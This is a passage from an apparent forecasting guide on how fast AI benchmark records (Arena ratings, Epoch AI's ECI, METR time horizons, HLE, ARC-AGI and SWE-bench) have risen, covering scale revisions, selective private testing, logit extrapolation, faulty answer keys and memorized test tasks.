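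Epoch AI first adjusts the scores for random guessing and faulty questions. On a test with four answer options, it rescales the results so that random guessing counts as zero, which turns a raw 85% into 80%. The first version of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of problems in its three easier tiers, so the highest meaningful score on those tiers was 57%. A raw 40% there becomes 70%. Where a model has results on both the first version and the corrected second version, Epoch AI uses only the second.

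METR's time horizons are among the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, so if the two series show similar progress, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate sources.

### What happens to old ECI values

Epoch AI redoes all its estimates whenever it adds models or benchmarks, and it warns that a model's ECI can therefore change without new tests of that model. One cause is a new benchmark on which few models have done well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, notes that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. When stronger models arrive and the estimated difficulty falls, the same score implies a lower capability.

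The scale can also stretch, because Epoch AI sets it by fixing the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If new results show that the real gap between them is 10% larger than Epoch AI had estimated, the gap still counts as 20 points, so all other distances shrink. A model that stood at 160, 30 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would then stand 30/1.1 = 27.3 points above it, at 157.3. A record could fall by nearly three points this way, with no change in the model or its scores. Because the two anchors have fixed values, they have no intervals, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

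The forecaster should therefore rebuild the whole ECI series from one download each time, and never add a new score to an old file. Epoch AI may also choose new anchors, which would change every score at once. The forecaster should still save a dated copy of every download, because the copies show how much old records typically move between updates, and a contract on the ECI settles on the value Epoch AI shows at the time, even if that value is later revised.

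### Private testing and the best of many versions

When a developer tests several versions of a model in private and picks one, luck inflates the chosen version's score. Singh and colleagues, a group led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, tried to measure by how much. They found 27 anonymous Meta models on the site before the release of Llama 4 in 2025, and ten from Google.

To demonstrate the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper also simulates how the best score rises with the number of versions, but the results are hard to use because one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and another a gain of about 50 points from 20.

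LMArena replied that the simulation had nothing to do with Arena's data. The simulation drew scores from a bell curve, and *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting the reply, points out that the result depends entirely on the width chosen for the curve. LMArena ran its own simulation based on real votes and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. It added that a benchmark is meant for choosing versions that really are better.

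A simple calculation supports LMArena's claim about how much luck raises the best score. If a margin of ±10 points is a 95% interval, the typical error in a score is about 5 points. The best of 27 identical versions would then score about 10 points too high, or two typical errors, and the best of 50 about 11. The 17-point difference between the identical copies is also ordinary noise, since their margins were above 20 points.

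Ten points is still a lot for the 1,550 contract, because the record was apparently only 11 points short of 1,550 in late November 2026. A developer that tested a few dozen versions could gain most of those 11 points by luck.

Gains from choosing a better version do not fade as new votes arrive, unlike gains from luck, but they may reflect the preferences of Arena's voters more than general AI progress. Singh and colleagues also trained a model on Arena's data, which raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this result is weak evidence about Arena scores because an AI model, not people, judged the answers.

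The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. LMSYS (2024) had published rules that let a developer test a model anonymously, see the result in private and withdraw the model. In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests the old rules were unclear on this. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, criticised Arena's first response for ignoring the main complaint, that the scores of the rejected versions stay hidden. Both sides had a commercial interest, since Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies.

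Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets every developer test multiple model versions, as capacity allows, and Arena still gives the results of unreleased versions only to the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit, such as three versions at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. Arena now labels every score from anonymous testing "preliminary", but LMArena had first planned such a label only for developers that tested more than ten versions in parallel.

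For each Arena record, the forecaster should note whether the score was preliminary and add a second reading from a few weeks later. A contract that pays out on a brief peak would have been settled on the first reading, but the second is a better basis for a trend. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by about 10 points in its first 17 days. That is roughly the drop to expect from luck alone when a developer tests 27 versions and publishes the one with the highest score, although new votes from a wider public could have had the same effect.

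## How fast open-ended scores have risen

Arena scores, the ECI and time horizons have no maximum, so their gains do not have to shrink the way gains in percentage scores do near 100%. Once a forecaster has a clean record series, the natural measure for a one-year contract is the record's gain over 12 months. The record moves in jumps, so a window that ends on the day of a strong release gives a higher rate than one that ends the day before. Comparing overlapping windows shows how much the rate depends on the end date.

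### Arena's yearly gain has roughly halved

The record score passed 1,300 points in September 2024, 1,450 in July 2025 and 1,500 in February 2026, according to Arena's dataset. It stood at 1,539 on 24 November 2026, according to DeFi Rate. The rise slowed from about 180 points a year in the first of these periods to 86 in the second and about 50 in the third.

Copies of the live table show that at least one of these dates is late. A copy from early 2025 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists a preview of xAI's Grok 3 first with 1,404 points, so the record had passed 1,350 and 1,400 by then. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automated copy from 12 June 2025, lists a Google model first with 1,478 points, so the record had passed 1,450 by mid-June at the latest. The dataset may lack some tables from that spring, or the July date may come from the view with style control. Both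 copies give the style-controlled rank in a separate column, which suggests that their scores are unadjusted, like those the threshold contracts use.

Prediction-market contracts help fill the remaining gaps. Traders treated Polymarket's 2025 contract on 1,500 as lost, so the unadjusted record probably ended that year below 1,500. The 1,550 contract for 2026 is still open, so the record has not yet reached 1,550. The table combines these limits with the dated scores.

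| Twelve months to | Record at the start | Record at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,300 or more | 1,478 to 1,499 | at most 199 |
| February 2026 | about 1,404 | 1,500 or slightly more | about 100 |
| June 2026 | 1,478 | 1,500 to 1,549 | 22 to 71 |
| November 2026 | 1,478 to 1,499 | 1,539 | 40 to 61 |

The yearly gain has shrunk even if the true values are at the favourable end of each range. The leader of November 2026 should win between 56% and 59% of comparisons with the leader of a year earlier, whereas a 100-point gain would give a 64% win rate.

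A change in Arena's scale could also make progress look slower. The record rose 61 points between 12 June 2025 and 24 November 2026, or about 42 a year. At 100 points a year it would have risen about 145, so Arena's revisions would have had to lower the leading scores by more than 80 points to account for the whole slowdown. Arena did change its vote filters and weights several times from July 2025. A forecaster can test this explanation by tracking the June 2025 leader's score in the dataset. If that score fell by much less than 80 points over the following months, most of the slowdown is real.

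The record also rose unevenly within 2026. In late October, Anthropic's best model had 1,516 points, ten fewer than Google's leader. If Anthropic's models had about that score when they led the table in September, the record rose about 16 points between February and September, then about 23 more in the eight weeks after Google's first Gemini 4 model joined the table on 30 September. A forecaster measuring the trend in September would have found a much slower pace than one measuring it in late November.

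### The ECI: 13 records in 21 months

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI fits separate straight lines to the ECI records of reasoning models and of other models. Since September 2024 the line has risen 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The table lists the reasoning records in Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026. The gain for o1-mini is over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the previous record holder.

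| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 | 133.0–138.0 | 6.64 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 | 142.6–147.3 | 1.96 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.43 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 | 146.0–151.3 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | fixed | 2.49 |
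| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.77 |

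A new record arrived every 53 days on average. After the first two, most gains were smaller than the margin of error, so it is uncertain whether Claude Fable 5 is more capable than GPT-5.5 Pro, though the overall upward trend is much more certain than any single gain.

Five of the 13 models are "pro" versions, which use more computing per answer. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points above GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 points above GPT-5.5. Some of the rise in the record therefore comes from using more computing per answer, although the latest record in the table belongs to a model that is not a pro version.

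The gain over 12 months looks less steady than the straight line.

| Twelve months to the end of | Record at the start | Record at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 126.19 | 130.00 | 3.81 |
| February 2025 | 126.51 | 142.67 | 16.16 |
| August 2025 | 130.00 | 150.00 | 20.00 |
| February 2026 | 142.67 | 156.22 | 13.55 |
| August 2026 | 150.00 | 162.48 | 12.48 |

The windows with the largest gains include the jumps to o1-mini and o1, which together added nearly 13 points in about three months. The two latest windows exclude both jumps and show gains of 12 to 14 points. A forecaster who treated the 20-point gain in the year to August 2025 as normal would have overestimated the following year's gain by more than 50%.

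The comparison with 6 points a year also needs care. Epoch AI's non-reasoning group runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its later members appeared when reasoning models already held the overall record. The score rose 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the last non-reasoning model to hold the overall record, or about 3 points a year. Non-reasoning models then gained 7.6 points in the eight months to GPT-4.5, or about 11 a year, so they may have sped up at about the same time. The early pace is uncertain because the interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1.

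Epoch AI regularly re-estimates its scores, but the old records have changed little so far. In an earlier Epoch AI analysis, whose newest model dates from December 2025, o3-pro had 148.75 points and Gemini 3 Pro had 153.99. By September 2026 they had 147.51 and 153.06. No record that appears in both versions moved by more than 1.3 points. Even so, re-estimation can change who holds a record. Gemini 3 Pro was about two points ahead of the ordinary GPT-5.2 in the earlier version and slightly behind it in the later one.

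Models set at least one more record after 1 September. Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Epoch AI later raised the score to 169. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, above Fable 5, so it also set a record if Anthropic released it before Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models topped the index in November.

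Epoch AI fitted the straight line before GPT-6 Astra appeared, so the model's score is a small test of it. The line gives 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra's first score was less than a point above the line, and its revised score of 169 is still within the interval. The line reaches 168.8 on 3 December.

Lee also reports separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores, nearly half a year's progress at the current rate, is not visible in a single ECI value.

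### METR's time horizons

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is 196 days for models since 2019 but 89 days for models since 2024, which suggests that growth has sped up. Epoch AI found that growth in time horizons became about 40% faster in October 2024, and that growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) became 90% faster in April 2024.

Growth across five leading models was uneven over nearly a year. The table lists them by release date and uses version 1.1 of METR's measure.

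| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doublings since the previous row | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 minutes | | |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 minutes | 1.01 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 minutes | 0.82 | 137 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 minutes | 0.58 | 188 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | about 12 hours | 1.17 | 62 |

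Over the full 346 days, the time horizon grew twelvefold, or 3.6 doublings at an average of one every 97 days. No single step comes close to that average, so the pace between two neighbouring models is a poor guide to the trend. With METR's estimate from its private tasks alone for the last model, Opus 4.6 (7 hours and 11 minutes), the average would be 122 days per doubling, although the starting value would also change if METR treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same way. The first four values date from before METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' time horizons most, so the last step may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

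Twelve hours is close to the 16 hours above which METR considered its measurements unreliable. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. The update adds much longer tasks, and some capabilities continue to grow exponentially.

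The update also includes work that a computer cannot check automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The update is the better source for the newest models' time horizons, but its values don't belong in the table above because its longer tasks make it a new version of the measure.

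The ECI offers a rough conversion between the two versions. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that 5 ECI points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's 131 days for models since 2023. The match is partly circular, since the ECI includes METR's results. The 5-point conversion also fits the latest models less well. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the ECI rose 13.2 points while the time horizon doubled 3.6 times, or about 3.7 points per doubling.

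Claude Fable 5 is 7.5 points above Opus 4.6, so extrapolating with the two conversion rates would give it a time horizon of about 34 or 49 hours. Naam objects to this kind of extrapolation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares such projections with data on how OpenAI's staff use its models, and finds that the length of task completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied. His objection concerns what a time horizon means for real work, but a contract on METR's figure would still settle on the benchmark.

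Some doublings may also be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human working time. He found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

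All the time horizons in the table are above that flat stretch, so their doublings should be about equally hard. Some earlier doublings were easier because they crossed it. The recent doublings were both faster and harder, so comparing doubling times alone would understate how much progress has sped up.

### Which measures sped up with reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures for a change of pace: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on the machine-learning problems of WeirdML V2.

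Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure and compared how well they predicted later data. On the first three measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The conclusion held across four ways of preparing the data, such as using only each company's main numbered releases.

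Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted them best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace might not show up.

Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up draw mostly on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes the fields convenient for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The measures also overlap, because the ECI draws on both METR's time horizons and the FrontierMath problems in the mathematics index.

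Epoch AI also cautions against attributing the change entirely to reasoning. Over the same few months, developers began to use more computing per answer and more reinforcement learning. Forecasters cannot separate these causes with the data, but they can still use the date of the change to decide which records belong in the reference class.

A second, more recent speed-up is harder to see in public scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a news report in Spanish, describes a METR study of Anthropic's internal data from November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the index of benchmarks that Anthropic uses, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR noted that the index covers tasks that are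 easy to check and might exaggerate the change, and that Anthropic had removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most useful.

The estimate includes models that Anthropic had not yet released, which leaderboards leave out. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the study, thezvi grants that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos, Anthropic's strongest class of models, and an otherwise unchanged rate.

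By a rough calculation from Epoch AI's public data, Anthropic's best ECI score rose 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose 22.4 points a year up to Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, in June 2026. If the second period ends instead with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Fable 5, the rate is 16.4 points a year. Much of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from one release, which is consistent with thezvi's alternative reading.

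The record across all companies sped up less than Anthropic's scores did. It rose about 15 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025, and 18 points a year from then until Fable 5. No model had beaten Fable 5 by the end of August 2026, and extending the second period to that date lowers its rate to 13.6 points a year. Part of Anthropic's faster pace came from catching up with OpenAI before overtaking it, and gains a company makes while behind do not raise the record.

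### Why Arena and the ECI move at different speeds

In the year to November 2026, Arena's record rose by between 40 and 61 points, well below its earlier pace. Over roughly the same period, the ECI record rose about 13 points, from Gemini 3 Pro's 153 to GPT-6 Astra's first score of 166, close to its trend of 14. The two scales use different units, so only their changes in pace can be compared.

The ECI and Arena's ratings are independent in a way that the ECI and METR's time horizons are not. The ECI needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI left out ratings like Arena's. The two measures also rank different models first. OpenAI set ten of the 13 ECI records in the table above, but DeFi Rate shows that Polymarket's monthly contracts on the best company in Arena's text ranking paid out on Google or Anthropic in all 15 months from August 2025 to October 2026.

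Kalshi's monthly contracts paid on a version of Claude Opus 4.6 from February through June 2026, so no listed newcomer was first at any month-end check. But between the end of February and the end of June, three new models raised the ECI record from 156.2 to 162.5.

The cause of the difference is mostly conjecture. One possibility is that visitors' everyday questions have become too easy to separate strong models. If both answers to a request for a recipe or a short email are good, the vote depends on taste, and even a much more capable model wins only a little more than half the time. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks to the ECI, but the difficulty of Arena's questions depends on what visitors type. In May 2026, Arena decided to count votes from longer, harder conversations, which may partly offset this. Voters could still recognize the Gemini 4 models as better, however, so the comparisons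 are still informative.

A second possibility is that developers train most heavily on the skills the ECI measures. This fits Epoch AI's finding that progress in mathematics and programming sped up. WeirdML V2 offers some support too, since it lies outside the focus of recent training and its scores kept rising at their old pace. Nobody has shown that the same explanation holds for Arena scores. Arena's voters also reward qualities such as tone and clarity, which a developer can improve without making a model better at mathematics.

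The mix of questions on Arena can also change. LMArena (2025) studied shifts in categories, languages and topics by comparing 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, before and after a new site design launched on 27 May. A change in the mix can raise or lower a model's score, depending on its strengths, even if the model stays the same. It could therefore move the record in either direction, and is not by itself evidence that the slowdown will last.

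These differences limit how well one scale predicts the other. GPT-5.5 Pro raised the ECI record by 3.2 points in April 2026, the largest gain since o1, but Anthropic still led Arena's text ranking at the end of April, May and June. A forecast for the 1,550 contract should therefore start from Arena's own recent gains of 40 to 61 points a year. A high ECI score for a new model makes a new Arena record more likely, but the 2026 records show no fixed rate for converting ECI points into Arena points.

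## How fast percentage scores rise, and where they stop

Forecasting with a fixed yearly gain in points works for Arena ratings and the ECI, which have no upper limit, but not for percentage scores, which can't exceed 100. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require a model to infer a rule from a few examples. A year later the best score was 95%, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. Another 64-point gain the following year would put the record at 159%.

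Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on it, and a year later the best score was 55%. Another 17-point gain would bring it to 72%, which is believable only because 55% is near the middle of the scale.

### Why the path is S-shaped

A record score plotted over time looks like a stretched S, because percentages change little near 0% or 100% even as models improve. The record barely rises while models are far too weak for the test, climbs steeply when their ability is close to the test's difficulty, and barely rises again once they are much stronger. Epoch AI notes that models improve so fast that they spend little time in the middle of the score range.

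As models improve, they first solve the few easy questions, then the many of medium difficulty, and finally the few hardest. The middle of the S-curve is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, because models start to solve most of them at about the same time. The more the questions vary in difficulty, the longer and gentler the climb.

### Measuring gains in logits

The logit turns an S-shaped path into a straight line:

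logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

The fraction p/(1 − p) gives the odds of a right answer, so a model that scores 80% has odds of 4 to 1. The forecaster converts past records to logits, extends the line, and converts the result back with the same logistic function that links the ECI to benchmark scores. For HLE, the past year looks like this:

logit(0.38) = ln(0.38/0.62) = −0.49

logit(0.55) = ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20

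gain = 0.20 − (−0.49) = 0.69

The gain of 0.69 in log-odds doubled the odds, because 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Doubling odds of 55 to 45 gives 110 to 45, or 71%. Doubling odds of 85 to 15 gives 170 to 15, or 92%. The same progress adds 16 points to a score of 55% but only 7 to a score of 85%.

| Starting score | After a gain of 0.69 logits | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
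| 38% | 55% | 17 |
| 55% | 71% | 16 |
| 85% | 92% | 7 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 |

A rise from 10% to 90% is a gain of 4.39 logits, which takes more than six years at 0.69 logits a year. ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 95% in a year, a gain of 3.74 logits. At that pace, going from 10% to 90% takes 14 months.

Logits are unreliable at both ends of the scale. The difference between 1% and 2% is 0.70 logits, as much as HLE gained in a year, so rounding can produce an apparent year of progress. A score of 100% has no finite logit. The usual remedy is to add half a right answer and half a wrong one, which turns 41 out of 41 into 41.5 out of 42, or 98.8%. On multiple-choice tests, forecasters should also rescale scores so that random guessing scores zero, as Epoch AI does for the ECI.

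### Past records on six benchmarks

For six benchmarks, the table shows the months from release to the first dated score above each mark. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions written by people with doctorates. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix 500 real bugs in open-source software. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 research-level mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar games without instructions. "Or fewer" means an earlier model may have passed the mark, and a dash means no dated score is available.

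| Benchmark | Released | Early record | About a year after release | Months to 50% | Months to 80% | Months to 90% | Latest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | – | – | – | 19 or fewer | 24 or fewer | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | 75% | 12 or fewer | 18 or fewer | 20 or fewer | 83% or 94% |
| HLE | January 2025 | 8% | 48% | 15 to 17 | not yet | not yet | 55% or 65% |
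| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 5% | 85% | 9 | 11 | 20 or fewer | 95% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 20% | 98% | 14 or fewer | 14 or fewer | 14 or fewer | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – | 5 | 5 or not yet | 5 or not yet | 63% or 99.9% |

Three of the benchmarks have two current records because the sources test models differently. For HLE, Epoch AI's best score is 55%, while LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranked Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first with 64.7%. The higher score probably comes from a run with tools such as web search. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI's best score is 83%, but CodingFleet, a coding-tool vendor, cites 93.9% from Anthropic's own report on Mythos Preview. A contract that pays if the SWE-bench Verified record reaches 90% would therefore pay based on Anthropic's figure but not Epoch AI's.

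The four older benchmarks other than HLE reached 80% within 19 months. Similarly, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. MMLU, a multiple-choice test from September 2020, lasted longer, with leading models passing 90% by 2024, according to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*. HLE is 22 months old, and scores on it are still far below 80%.

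A record can also stay near zero and then rise within weeks. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best model scored 0.50% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, scored 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is about 3 logits in eight weeks. A forecaster who looked only at the benchmark's first three months would have seen almost no progress.

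### Gains over the past year

Yearly gains in logits can be compared across benchmarks at different stages. The next table uses Epoch AI's scores for the leading models of November and December 2025 and its best scores in November 2026. Some figures come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*.

| Benchmark | Late 2025 | November 2026 | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 83% | 0.59 |
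| HLE | 38% | 55% | 0.69 |
| GPQA Diamond | 93% | 97% | 0.89 |
| Chess Puzzles | 48% | 83% | 1.67 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 46% | 94% | 2.91 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2) | 75% | 99% | 3.50 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 95% | 3.74 |
| Mystery Game Puzzles | 23% | 95% | 4.15 |

The fastest benchmark gained seven times as much as the slowest. The median gain, about 2.3 logits, would take HLE from 55% to 92% in a year, while HLE's own pace would take it to 71%. The forecaster's choice between the two rates depends on whether whatever held HLE back will continue to do so.

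The pace can also change on a single benchmark. ARC-AGI-2's record rose from 5% in June 2025 to 85% in February 2026, a gain of 4.7 logits in about eight months. GPT-5.5 also scored 85.0% in April 2026 (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). By mid-November the record was 95%, a gain of only 1.2 logits in nine months. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line on the logit scale would have predicted more than 99%.

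### Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 compared

The same models took HLE and ARC-AGI-2, so model quality cannot explain the difference. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had the highest HLE score, 48.4% (Live Science, *Acing this new AI exam*, 2026). It scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2 (*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*). Over the whole year, the ECI record rose 20 points, from Gemini 3 Pro's 153 to 173, well above its trend of 14. Each one-point rise in the ECI corresponded to a rise of about 0.19 logits on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.035 on HLE.

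One likely cause is how much difficulty varies within each benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's ARC competition, reports that the designers of ARC-AGI-2 evened out the difficulty of its tasks. All the tasks also have the same format, so a model that gets better at inferring rules improves on most of them at once. HLE covers more than 100 subjects, and its questions range from the family tree of Jason in Greek myth to the forces on a sliding block, so progress in mechanics doesn't help a model answer the question about Jason.

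Breadth cannot be the whole explanation, though. SimpleQA Verified also tests scattered facts, and its record rose from 46% to 94% in the same year.

A second possible cause is that extra computing helps more on ARC puzzles than on HLE questions. A model can check a proposed rule against a puzzle's examples and try again if it fails, but an HLE question has nothing to check an answer against. According to ARC Prize, which runs the tests, the best verified commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 in early December 2025, shortly before GPT-5.2 came out, was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. A system that used Gemini 3 Pro to refine its answers repeatedly had already reached 54%.

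Leaked tasks may also have raised scores. The 120 tasks behind ARC-AGI-2's published scores are not public, but testers have sent them to commercial models through the companies' servers. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges some risk that they leaked. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed.

HLE's first-year gain also overstates how much models improved. The organisers tested every submitted question on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly, which made the starting score of 8.3%, by OpenAI's o1, artificially low. A new model of similar ability that made different mistakes would have scored higher. The record score rose about 2.3 logits in the first 13 months, but part of that rise came from the filter, so the past year's gain of 0.69 logits is a better guide to the next year.

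### Wrong answer keys

The same filter lets wrong answer keys through, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Question writers tried more than 70,000 submissions, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. If 2% of all submissions, or 1,400, had wrong keys, nearly all of those would pass the filter and make up about 11% of the 13,000. Experts then reviewed the questions that passed, but they spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check it fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

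FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, found in an audit reported by The Decoder that published literature contradicted about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. The exam's makers then ran their own check and put the error rate at 18%. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba went through all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A repair can be as small as adding a missing condition or correcting notation, so these figures don't mean that most of the answers are wrong.

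The change in scores gives a better estimate of how much of the exam was faulty. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the repaired exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions that had a faulty statement or answer. If almost all of the gain came from those questions, they make up about a quarter of the exam (8.5/35 = 24%). This estimate may be too high, because the team used models' answers to find suspicious questions, which favours corrections that agree with the models.

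If a fifth of the questions have wrong keys, a model that knows every right answer scores about 80%. The forecaster can build such a ceiling, c, into the logit:

logit with ceiling = ln(s/(c − s)), where s is the score

With a ceiling of c = 0.8, HLE's rise from 38% to 55% is a gain of 0.89 instead of 0.69. Another year at that pace would bring the score to 67%, compared with 71% without a ceiling, so the central forecast would miss a 70% threshold instead of passing it. A threshold of 80% would be almost out of reach however fast models improve, unless they give the same wrong answers as the answer key.

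### Faulty tests and hard questions

SWE-bench Verified shows that models can beat a ceiling of this kind. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) noted that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 problems, the tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests checked for features that the task didn't ask for, and the other seven had other faults.

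If nobody could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, just above Epoch AI's best score of 83%. But Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it failed only about 30 problems and must have solved at least 51 of the 82.

Memorization may explain part of this. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 test whether three other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had memorized any of the tasks. All three could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some tasks. The bugs and their fixes are public, so models can learn them in training. A contract pays on the published score whatever the source of the improvement,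 so the forecaster should treat 83.6% as a level where progress slows, not as a limit.

The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so its 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362. Applying it to the whole benchmark would give a ceiling of about 41%, which models passed long ago.

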